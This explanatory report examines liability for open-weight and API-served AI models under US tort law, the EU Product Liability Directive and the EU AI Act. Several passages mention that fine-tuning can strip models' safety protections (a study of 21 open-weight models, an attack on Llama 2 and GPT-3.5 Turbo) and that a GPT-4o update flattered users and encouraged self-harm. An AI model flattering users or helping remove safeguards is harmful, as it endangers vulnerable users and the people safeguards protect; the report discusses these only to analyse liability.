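# Liability for Open-Weight AI Models and for Models Served Through an API

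## What changes when a model's weights are published

A company that has trained an AI model can keep it on its own computers and answer requests over the internet, as OpenAI does with GPT and Anthropic with Claude. Or it can publish the model's weights, which anyone can then copy, run and alter, as Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek have done. When a published model injures someone, several companies may have contributed to the harm, and the one that trained the model may never have heard of the others. Courts have little experience with either arrangement. Ramakrishnan (2026) writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that American courts started to decide the first major batch of suits over AI models only in the last few years, while legislatures have started to change the liability rules.

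### Weights, fine-tuning and access

Ramakrishnan defines a model as a complex mathematical function that maps inputs to outputs. For example, it may take in text and produce more text. The output depends on the weights, which are numbers that the developer (the party that trains the model) adjusts repeatedly during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it, while everyone else has to send requests to someone who has them.

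Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data to change what it does. It costs far less than training a new model because the developer has already paid for the original training, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts at hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model. A party that fine-tunes or otherwise alters another party's model is a modifier. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes modifiers as numerous and spread across the globe, from individuals to large corporations, and notes that they often adapt a model to one field, such as healthcare. The business that uses the finished model in a product or service is the deployer, and it can also be the modifier.

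With hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's computers, and users reach the model through an app or an API, a programming interface through which one company's software sends requests to another's. With an open-weight release, anyone can download the weights. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves the term "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code. Meta's Llama models, for instance, come with a restrictive licence and without the training code. The release of the weights is what matters for liability, because a stranger can run and alter the model with the weights alone.

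A company can release both closed and open-weight models. Meta released a closed model, Muse Wonder, and three days later published the weights of another, Muse Spark Open, as Patience (2026) reports in the newsletter *Patience on AI*. Open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed models, according to an MIT Technology Review article that *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises.

Some arrangements fall between publishing a model's weights and only serving the model through an API. Some developers sell fine-tuning through their own API: the customer uploads training data, and the developer trains the model and keeps the altered version on its own computers. The customer is then a modifier who has never held the weights. Other companies, called hosts, store or run weights that somebody else published. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight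 Models* notes that users who want such a model will typically fetch it from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. To a user, a published model on a host's server can look exactly like a closed one, although the host did not train it.

A model can also move from API access to published weights. When the Chinese developer Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it first let vetted security partners try the model in controlled settings, then opened API access, and published the weights last, after safety tests. Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI describe this sequence in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).

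### The controls a developer gives up

A developer has four controls over a model it hosts, but loses them over every copy it publishes. If someone else hosts a copy, that host gains some of these controls.

| Control | Developer hosts the model | Another company runs the published weights | User runs a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | Developer can keep them | Host can keep them | Only the user can keep them |
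| Refusing or cutting off users | Developer can do it | Host can do it, on its own service | Nobody can do it |
| Updates | Reach every user at once | Reach the host's customers if the host installs them | Reach the copy only if the user installs them |
| Withdrawal | Developer can switch the model off | Host can stop serving it; other copies remain | Nobody can recall it |

Fine-tuning through the developer's API belongs in the first column, even though someone else has shaped what the model does.

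Logs let a developer look for patterns of abuse and trace them to a customer. Tse and colleagues write that the developer can do neither once the weights are published. An injured person also needs a record to show what a model told its user, but if the model was a downloaded copy, only the deployer may have that record, or it may not exist. The developer can truthfully say that it did not know what the model told the user.

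A provider's power to refuse requests depends partly on filters outside the weights. Anthropic screens requests to its hosted models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut accounts, according to an article in *Media Monitor*. Someone who runs a downloaded model can leave such filters out, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) observes. The model's safety training is contained in the weights, but fine-tuning can undo it. *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, from the University of Waterloo, reports that people could alter all 21 of the popular open-weight language models tested to get past their built-in protections. A well-meaning modifier may also weaken a safeguard without noticing. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which harmless fine-tuning brought out harmful behaviour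 in relatively safe models.

A developer can update or withdraw a model it hosts, but it cannot recall weights it has published. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose published weights were being downloaded more than three million times a month. Hosted models can also be withdrawn abruptly. On June 12, 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use two of its models. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both off for all customers worldwide, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the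 Risks of Open-Weight Models*. A platform such as Hugging Face can delete a published model, which Bengio and colleagues think stops many casual wrongdoers, but copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere remain available.

Hosting a model gives its developer only partial control over its use. Researchers have removed a hosted model's safeguards through the developer's own fine-tuning service. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a demonstration of the same attack on the open-weight Llama 2 and the hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo. A hosting developer sees the requests that a customer's app sends, but it may not learn what the app's users do with the answers. Publishing the weights also benefits careful users. A hospital can run the model on its own machines and keep patient data on site, and outside researchers can examine the weights for flaws.

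Williams and colleagues point out that someone who modifies a model may know too little about the underlying model to spot the risks of a change, while the developer cannot foresee every change that others will make.

### The legal terms

A tort is an act or omission that causes harm for which a court will grant a remedy, usually money. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law that judges have developed case by case, and it applies to a new technology even before any legislature has acted.

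Negligence is liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for the US Congress, gives the four elements that a claimant must ordinarily prove:

- **Duty.** The defendant owed the claimant some degree of care. An essay in Lawfare applies the general rule to AI developers: a company owes reasonable care to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they have a contract with it.
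- **Breach.** The defendant fell short of that care.
- **Causation.** The breach led to the injury, in two senses. The injury would not have happened but for the breach, and the breach was also its proximate cause, meaning that the link between them is direct enough for a court to hold the defendant responsible. Typically a defendant answers only for injuries that it could reasonably have anticipated.
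- **Damage.** The claimant suffered a kind of harm that courts recognise. Bodily injury and damage to property qualify. Courts are more reluctant when the only loss is financial.

When a model's weights are published, proximate cause is likely to be the hardest element to prove, because someone else's decision often comes between the release and the injury.

Under strict product liability, a claimant doesn't have to prove that the seller was careless, only that a commercial seller sold a product that was defective at the time and that the defect caused the injury. One reason courts give for the rule is that a business can bear the loss, or insure against it, more easily than the injured person. The classic American statement is section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, from the mid-1960s. A Restatement is a summary of case law by the American Law Institute, a private body, and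 binds nobody until courts adopt it. The vast majority of states have adopted section 402A, according to CALI's casebook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*. The section applies only if the product reaches the user "without substantial change in the condition in which it is sold". Fine-tuning changes a model, but whether the change is substantial depends on each legal system's definition.

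The *Restatement (Third)* of 1998 sorts defects into three kinds. A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, as when one bottle of tablets leaves the factory at double strength. It has a design defect, which affects every unit, when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks. It has a warning defect when its instructions about foreseeable risks are missing or inadequate.

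The outcome of a case can depend on how the defect is classified. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007, reprinted by CALI), the owner of a new truck said that its rear axle had come loose and made him crash, while Ford said that the crash had torn the axle loose. A jury found that a manufacturing defect had caused the accident and awarded the owner $215,380. The Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had asked the jury about a manufacturing defect without asking whether the truck deviated from Ford's specifications. Design defects provoke the most argument. Keating's *Is The Third Restatement of Design Defect A Defective Product?* describes American law as sharply divided between two tests. One treats a design as defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect, while the other requires the claimant to point to a safer design that the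 maker could reasonably have used.

Every download of a given set of weights is identical, so complaints about a model will probably concern its design or warnings far more often than its manufacture. The *Restatement (Third)* judges a product as it stood at the time of sale or distribution. Unlike published weights, a hosted model that its developer alters every few weeks has no obvious moment of sale or distribution.

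Under joint and several liability, when more than one defendant is at fault, the claimant may collect the whole sum from any of them, and that defendant must then try to recover the others' shares. Kennedys' *The Consequences of Being Even 1% Liable*, a law firm's note, describes a driver in Los Angeles who was high on drugs, ran a stop sign and left a passenger with permanent brain damage. The passenger sued the driver and the city, which had not trimmed the bushes at the junction. The jury awarded $2,160,000 and found the city 22 percent responsible. The driver had no money, so the city paid all of it. California's voters later changed the rule. When someone alters an AI model, they may well have no money to pay damages while the developer has plenty.

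### Two examples

In the **dosage example**, a developer trains a general model, a second firm fine-tunes it to recommend medicine doses, and a pharmacy app runs the fine-tuned model. The app shows a patient a dose several times too high, and the patient takes it and suffers lasting injury. Nobody intended harm, and at first it is unclear whether the error came from the original training or the fine-tuning.

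In the hosted version, the firm fine-tunes the model through the developer's API, and the app sends each patient's question to the developer's computers. The developer can log the request that led to the error. It could have barred customers from using its service for medical dosing, and it can correct the model or switch it off the same day.

If the weights are published, the firm downloads them, fine-tunes them on its own machines and passes the altered model to the pharmacy app, which runs it on rented servers. The developer has dealt with neither company and has no log. If the developer later publishes a corrected model, the app will keep using the old one until somebody repeats the fine-tuning on the new weights.

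In the **misuse example**, a stranger deliberately removes a model's safeguards and uses the altered model to break into a factory's control system. A machine starts without warning and injures a worker who has never used the model. The stranger has too little money to be worth suing.

In the hosted version, the stranger opens an account with the developer, fine-tunes the model through the API with data that the developer's checks fail to catch, and plans the attack through the same account. The developer can keep the training data and the requests. When the developer closes the account, the stranger loses access to the fine-tuned model.

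Suppose a model's weights are published, and a stranger downloads them, alters the model and uses it in an attack, all on a private computer. The developer learns of the attack from the news, if at all, and has no account to close. The stranger still has the altered model and can post it online for others to download.

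## The European Union's new Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the European Union's 1985 product liability rules on 9 December 2026. Member states must write the directive into their own law, and Article 3 generally forbids stricter or more lenient national rules. An injured person must prove that a product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused the damage, but does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

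The directive's articles are binding. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, help courts interpret the articles but cannot override them. Much of the directive's text on AI and open-source software is in the recitals, so several of the answers below are less certain than they look.

### Software as a product

Article 4 includes software in the definition of a product. Under recital 13, software counts as a product whether customers store it on a device, access it over a network or subscribe to it as a service, and AI systems are among the examples of software. A company that offers its model only through an API therefore supplies a product.

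Neither the directive nor the German bill to transpose it defines software. The reasons attached to the bill explain that this leaves the law open to future technology (Bundesregierung, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). In its entry in the federal register of lobbying, the German internet industry association eco criticised the lack of definitions for "software" and "AI" (Lobbyregister, *Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026).

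The gap matters for published weights because recital 13 also excludes information, such as e-books and "the mere source code of software". A file of weights does nothing until another program loads it, so a developer could argue that the file is only information. That argument would probably fail because weights are more like a finished program than source code. People cannot read them, and a computer calculates with them directly.

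Only natural persons can claim. Article 6 covers these kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and anything the owner uses exclusively for work;
- loss or corruption of data that the victim does not use professionally.

Purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy are not by themselves grounds for a claim. Claimants no longer have to bear the first €500 of property damage (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*), and Germany's overall cap on a manufacturer's liability for personal injury also ends.

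### Manufacturers and component makers

A manufacturer is anyone who develops or produces a product, has someone else design or make it, or puts their own name on it. A pharmacy chain that sells a contractor's app under its own brand is a manufacturer even if it wrote none of the code. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, an importer and certain intermediaries may be liable too.

A component is any item, tangible or not, that someone integrates into a product or connects to it. The product's manufacturer is liable for a defective component that it built in or agreed to. The component's manufacturer is also liable if the component made the product defective. Liability is joint and several, and under the German bill the companies share the cost mainly according to how much of the damage each caused.

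A component maker is not liable if it proves that the fault lay in the larger product's design or in the instructions that the product's manufacturer gave it. For example, if a model correctly gives an amount in milligrams but the app displays the number as grams, the app's design is at fault, and the model's developer can raise this defense.

A software maker whose staff and turnover are small enough for it to count as a micro or small enterprise can also protect itself by contract. The company that builds in its software can agree not to recover compensation from it. A small fine-tuning firm could use this rule, but the largest developers could not. The agreement does not affect the victim's claim, because Article 15 bars any contract term that limits liability towards an injured person. The liability disclaimers in the widely used MIT and Apache 2.0 licences would not stop an injured patient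 from suing under the directive.

### Free and open-source releases

Article 2 excludes free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Recital 14 describes such software as having openly shared source code and a licence that lets anyone run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve it. Both parts of that description are hard to apply to AI models.

Developers of open-weight models often withhold the training code and data. Weights alone are therefore not "source code" if the term means everything a programmer would need to rebuild the software. The argument that they are source code is stronger if the term means the form in which people normally modify the software, because fine-tuning starts from the weights. A developer that succeeds with this argument might also invoke recital 13, under which mere source code is not a product at all. But the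 legislature seems unlikely to have meant to exempt commercial AI models in this way.

Some licences raise a similar difficulty. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence did not give "anyone" the freedom to run the software, because it required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, and an attached policy prohibited certain uses. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b under Apache 2.0, which has no such limits.

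Whether the release is commercial probably matters more than either point. The directive covers software, open source or not, only if someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity, because only then does it count as reaching the market. A free release can still be commercial. Article 4 covers products supplied free of charge, and recital 26 gives the example of goods handed out in a sponsoring campaign. Supplying software in exchange for personal data is also commercial, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

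A company that publishes weights for free can still argue that it has not supplied them to the market. Under recital 14, posting open-source software on an open repository does not count as supplying it to the market unless the posting is part of a commercial activity. The recital gives two examples of commercial supply, which are supply in exchange for a price and supply in exchange for personal data. But a company that pays staff to build a model, and releases it to attract customers for its paid services, looks much more like the sponsor in recital 26 than like a volunteer. The case for treating the release as commercial is even stronger if the company also sells hosted access to the same model.

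The table applies these tests to four earlier releases, as if each had first appeared after 9 December 2026 on the same terms.

| Model | Licence and materials | Supplier | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | Apache 2.0, with training code and data | Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit | Outside the directive |
| gpt-oss-120b | Apache 2.0, without training code or data | OpenAI, which sells access to other models | Probably covered |
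| DeepSeek-R1 | MIT, without training code or data | DeepSeek, which also sold access to this model | Covered, unless posting the weights counts as separate from the sales |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta's own licence, with restrictions | Meta, a company with many commercial products | Probably covered |

Recital 14 treats a non-profit's open-source releases as non-commercial only "in principle", so non-profit status alone does not guarantee the exclusion. The exclusion ends if the non-profit starts to charge for the software.

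A manufacturer that builds excluded software into a commercial product is liable for any defect in that software, and the software's original author is not. The German bill states this in its rule on components. A company that builds a medical app on a university's free model is therefore liable for defects in the model, and it has no other manufacturer to share the liability with.

### When a modifier becomes the manufacturer

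Under Article 8, a person becomes a manufacturer by substantially modifying a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplying it or putting it to commercial use. Someone who fine-tunes a model at home as a hobby does not meet this test.

To decide whether a modification is substantial, a court first looks for a threshold in EU or national product safety rules, such as the General Product Safety Regulation. Whether the AI Act's compute threshold for fine-tuning could serve as one is a separate question. If the safety rules set no threshold, both of these conditions must hold:

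1. The change alters the product's original performance, purpose or type, and the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee it.
2. The change alters the nature of the hazard, creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

Recital 39 is looser, requiring only a change of intended function or of risk profile, but the article prevails. Repairs that do not amount to a substantial modification create no liability under the directive. In January 2026 the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, asked for clearer wording on this point. Its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) proposed that installation, repair and maintenance normally should not count as substantial modifications.

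Fine-tuning can easily meet the second condition, even when the modifier means well. The first condition is harder to apply because a general model has no narrow purpose to depart from. Developers know that customers will fine-tune their models for medicine, law and customer service. If a developer's risk assessment covers medical fine-tuning, the developer foresaw the change, and the modifier may not become a manufacturer under this rule. A developer with a thorough risk assessment could therefore find it harder to shift responsibility than one whose assessment barely covers fine-tuning. But the modifier may still be a manufacturer under the ordinary definition if it develops its own product from the model or sells one under its own name.

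The words "outside the manufacturer's control" cause a bigger problem for open-weight models. Under Article 4, a modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer makes it or "authorises or consents to" someone else making it. An open licence expressly permits anyone to modify the model. Read literally, Article 4 would put every fine-tuned copy within the developer's control and make the developer liable for defects that strangers introduced.

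Courts will probably require more than a general licence to find that a manufacturer consented. Under recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent to the integration of a component merely by making it technically possible or by failing to prohibit it. The recital concerns components, and an open licence goes further than a failure to prohibit, but the recital suggests that consent means approving something specific. The literal reading would also mean that Article 8 rarely applied to open-source software. The German bill does not settle whether a general licence is enough. It treats a modifier as the manufacturer only if the original manufacturer did not agree, and it uses the broad word *Einverständnis* (agreement) because the narrower German terms refer only to formal legal acts.

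A developer could reduce this risk by prohibiting certain modifications in its licence, such as those for medical dosing, because it could then show that it never agreed to them. But such a restriction would weaken any claim that the model is free and open-source software.

A modifier that counts as a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the defect relates to a part of the product that the modification did not affect. A refurbisher who replaces a phone's battery could use this defence by showing that the screen caused the injury. The defence is poorly suited to fine-tuning because full fine-tuning can alter every weight in the model. Some methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on, but the add-on still influences every answer. A modifier would have to show that the original model made the same mistake and that its own training did not contribute to it.

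The original developer has a different defence, which requires it to prove that the defect probably did not exist when it first supplied the model, or arose later. Both defences fail if the evidence cannot establish where an error came from, but the claimant must still show that each defendant's product was defective.

### Control after release

Under the directive, a manufacturer also keeps control of a product for as long as it can supply software updates, either itself or through another company.

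A court normally judges a product's safety as of the date the product reached the market. If the manufacturer retains control after that, the court uses the date when control ends. The German federal government (Bundesregierung) explains in its reasons that if the manufacturer still has control when the injury happens, the court should use the date of the injury. A hosted model therefore has to meet the safety expectations that apply on the day it generates its answer.

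Second, the manufacturer cannot avoid liability by proving that the defect arose after release if the cause was an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within its control. This rule addresses changes like OpenAI's faulty update to GPT-4o. Under Recital 51, nobody has to provide updates. But a host that leaves an unsafe model unchanged must pay for the injuries that a necessary update would have prevented.

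The third consequence concerns the defence in Article 11, which protects a manufacturer if even the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect, regardless of what the manufacturer itself knew. For a hosted model, the relevant knowledge includes everything that researchers discover while the developer retains control. If control over published weights ends on release, a developer could still use the defence for a weakness that researchers discovered a year later. The defence is unlikely to succeed for either kind of developer in a case about a confident false answer, since language models are well known to produce them. Member states may restrict the defence for particular products.

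It is unclear whether a developer's control over published weights ends on release. The developer cannot change copies on other people's computers, and under recital 51 it is not liable for a missing security update if supplying or installing one was beyond its control. But a developer that regularly posts corrected versions has the ability to supply updates. A court could decide that the developer must offer a safe version for as long as it can, and that whoever holds a copy is then responsible for installing it. This reasoning is weakest for a fine-tuned model, because the original developer's correction has no effect until the modifier repeats the fine-tuning on the corrected version.

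Claims expire ten years after the product first reaches the market, or after 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period for the modified product, but an ordinary update does not. A host that keeps substantially modifying its model could therefore face claims indefinitely, while claims over unmodified weights eventually expire.

### Evidence and presumptions

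A claimant who shows that their claim is plausible may ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to compile new documents from the information it has and present them in an easily understood form.

The directive's disclosure duty covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. A developer that has published its weights can hand over its test results and training records, but not the logs of a conversation on a host's server, even though those logs could decide a case. National law determines what third parties must produce. The German government expects disclosure requests in about 1,000 German cases a year and estimates that each will take a company 40 minutes. That estimate seems far too low for a dispute about how a company trained a large AI model.

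Under Article 10, a court presumes that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence it has to disclose.
- The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage. Recital 46 includes a product that cannot keep the logs that the law requires.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

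If the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused it.

Another presumption, which could matter most for AI, applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then needs to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. Recital 48 mentions machine learning, and claimants do not have to explain how an AI system works or why that makes their case hard to prove. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

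A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, given how the manufacturer presents it and how people will foreseeably use it. A wrong answer is therefore not always a defect. A general chatbot and an app sold for calculating doses create different expectations. Warnings are relevant to this assessment, but they cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

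### The dosage example under the directive

The patient in the dosage example has suffered a personal injury, which the directive covers. In both versions, the company behind the pharmacy app is a manufacturer, and an app that recommends several times the correct dose is very likely defective. The firm that fine-tuned the model is liable as well, either as the maker of a component or as the manufacturer of the modified model. The developer's position differs between the two versions.

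In the hosted version, the developer trained the altered model on its own computers at the firm's request, so the modification was within the developer's control. It cannot argue in its defence that the error arrived with the fine-tuning. It could also have corrected the model at any time before the patient received the answer. Its best defence is probably the one for component makers, on the grounds that the firm's training data contained the wrong doses and that supplying the data amounted to giving instructions. If this fails, the patient can collect the full sum from the developer. The patient can also ask for the logs, and if the developer withholds them, the court will presume a defect.

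In the published version, the developer may fall outside the directive if it released the model non-commercially as open-source software. A commercial developer can still argue that the weights were sound when it published them. The patient has one advantage because the original weights are still available, so an expert can put the same question to the original and the fine-tuned model many times and compare the answers. If only the fine-tuned model recommends the dangerous dose, the firm will probably be liable rather than the developer. If both models recommend it, the developer may still argue that nobody was entitled to expect safe dosing advice from a general model.

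So the patient has a claim in both versions, but in the published one the claim may be only against the app company and the firm. If neither can pay, Article 8 allows but does not require member states to compensate victims through a special scheme.

The worker in the misuse example has a harder case. Article 13 does not reduce a manufacturer's liability when a third party also contributed to the damage, and recital 55 gives the example of an intruder who exploits a security flaw. But that rule applies only if the product is defective, so it fits the maker of the factory's control system, if that system was insecure, more naturally than the developer of the model the intruder used. To succeed against the developer, the worker would have to show that people are entitled to expect safeguards that a determined criminal cannot remove. That argument is more plausible for the hosted model, which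 the developer itself retrained and ran. The stranger supplied nothing commercially and so does not become a manufacturer.

### Older models and national laws

The 1985 rules continue to apply to products that reached the market before 9 December 2026, even if the injury happens years later. Weights that Meta, OpenAI and DeepSeek published before that date will largely remain under these rules. Like the new directive, the 1985 rules impose liability without fault, but lawyers have long disagreed about whether they cover software that comes without a physical object.

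Article 2 applies the new rules to products supplied "after 9 December 2026", and Article 21 keeps the old rules for products supplied before that date, so neither covers the day itself. *Liability for defective products*, the European Parliament's summary of the law, repeats the wording of Article 2. The German bill fills the gap by applying the old law up to and including 8 December. It is also unclear whether weights first posted in 2025 count as a new product when someone downloads them in 2027. EU law treats each physical unit of a product as reaching the market separately, but a file that has stayed unchanged on a website may not be comparable.

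Old models can still give rise to claims under the new law. A company that launches an app in 2027 is the manufacturer of a new product and is liable for the 2025 model inside it. A substantial modification also creates a new product, whether someone fine-tunes old weights or a host overhauls a model it already serves.

Germany is replacing its 1989 product liability act with a new one. The government sent its bill to the Bundestag, the federal parliament, in February 2026, and the first reading followed on 4 March (A&O Shearman, *Germany*). The vote was scheduled for 8 October (Hausding, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026), and the Bundestag passed the law that week (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). The new rules cover apps, other software and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026).

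The German government's bill follows the directive closely, as Article 3 requires. It keeps the defence for undiscoverable defects and the existing exception to it for genetically modified organisms. Most medicines stay under a separate German liability law. That law covers only the medicine itself, so a claim would remain against the makers of an app that recommended too high a dose.

Austria is late in transposing the directive. Its draft was open for comment until 12 November, and on 4 December Januschewsky reported that the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. A directive does not by itself create obligations between private parties, so until Austria transposes it, a person injured there by a new AI product will have to rely on the existing Austrian statute. Courts must interpret that statute in line with the directive as far as its wording allows. If that is not enough,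 the victim may be able to claim compensation from the Austrian state for failing to transpose the directive on time.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Product liability does not help a patient injured by a hospital's careless use of a sound model, or an applicant whom a bank's model rejected because of ethnicity. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims in September 2022, on the same day as the new product rules. It would have allowed courts to order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. Under certain conditions, it would also have required courts to presume that the defendant's fault caused the AI system's output, so that the victim did not have to trace the connection through the model.

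The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. It withdrew it later that year, despite opposition from Axel Voss, who was in charge of the proposal in the European Parliament. Each country's law therefore still governs claims based on fault. In Germany, a claimant must show that the defendant breached a duty of care and was at fault, and cannot rely on the new presumptions.

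The Directive exempts a non-profit that publishes model weights outside any commercial activity. The non-profit can still be liable in negligence, for instance if it ignored clear signs that its model gave dangerous medical advice. An injured patient would have to prove that the non-profit was careless and that this caused the injury, and the non-profit would have no record of the conversation.

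## When a fine-tuner becomes a provider under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI companies before any harm occurs. Its rules for general-purpose models apply to the provider, meaning whoever develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether paid or free. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model may become a provider too, but the Act does not specify how large a change that takes.

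The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a numerical threshold for when a modifier becomes a provider. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a final interpretation of the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They expressly do not apply to liability law, so a modifier that stays below the threshold can still face a claim for damages.

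### What a provider has to do

A general-purpose model can competently perform many different tasks. As a rule of thumb, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and its training took more than 10²³ FLOP (arithmetic operations). The research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with that much computation, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. A model that can only transcribe speech does not qualify, however much computation its training took.

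Article 53 requires every provider to:

- document how it trained and tested the model, and show this to the authorities on request;
- give information about the model to companies that build it into their own AI systems;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training content.

A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU. Offering a model through an API and posting its weights for download both place it on the market. If a developer uploads its weights to a platform that another company runs, the developer is the provider. The developer can avoid this role by clearly excluding the EU from the model's distribution and use. If another company still builds the model into a product for the EU market, that company becomes the provider.

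Article 55 adds heavier duties for models with systemic risk, which are the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can designate others. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks it poses to society, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. A provider can contest the classification with evidence that its model is less capable than expected from its training compute. Citing the model's safeguards is not enough, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing the risk, not as proof that there is none.

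### Relief for open-source models

A provider that releases a model as free and open-source software does not have to prepare the technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model or appoint a representative. The legislature reasoned that publishing the weights and information about the model's architecture and use already makes the model transparent. The copyright policy and the training summary are still required because weights reveal little about the training data.

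To qualify, the licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence does not qualify if it bans commercial use or, like Meta's Llama 3.1 licence, requires the largest companies to get separate permission. The Commission accepts terms that prohibit uses that would seriously endanger safety or fundamental rights, provided that the terms are proportionate and do not unfairly target particular users. For example, a licence that bans using the model for unsupervised medical dosing might still qualify.

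To keep the AI Act's relief, the developer also may not charge for the model. The Commission counts some indirect arrangements as charging, such as requiring a support contract or offering the model only on the developer's own website alongside paid advertisements. Optional paid services are allowed, so a developer can probably sell hosted access and keep the relief as long as the weights stay free for everyone. Those sales make it more likely that the release counts as commercial under the Product Liability Directive and that the developer is liable. DeepSeek could therefore benefit from the AI Act's relief for its R1 model and still be a manufacturer under the directive. The relief does not require the developer to release the training code or data.

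The Act's open-source exemptions do not apply to a model with systemic risk, because openness gives outsiders information about a very capable model but does not make it less dangerous. The provider must keep assessing and reducing the risks throughout the model's life. Recital 112 acknowledges that compliance may be more difficult after an open-source release, so the provider has to do most of the work before publishing.

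### The 2026 amendments and enforcement

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act from 27 July 2026. It postpones the duties for high-risk AI systems, which are finished products for sensitive uses such as medicine or hiring. It also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images, and simplifies paperwork for smaller companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) confirms that the amendments do not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models. The amended Act still covers American and Chinese developers because it applies to providers wherever they are established, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

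The model duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can now demand information, examine models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also request that a provider recall a model, but this is of little use once the weights have been published. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

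The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the requests went to dozens of companies, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, by late November the Commission had put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and campaigners were urging it to move on to evaluations, removal from the market and fines. The AI Office may lack the staff for this. Lawfare's *How Much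 Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that found the office's planned staffing and budget inadequate.

### The one-third test

Under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of the altered model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. This is not a fixed rule, but the guidelines give no other concrete test.

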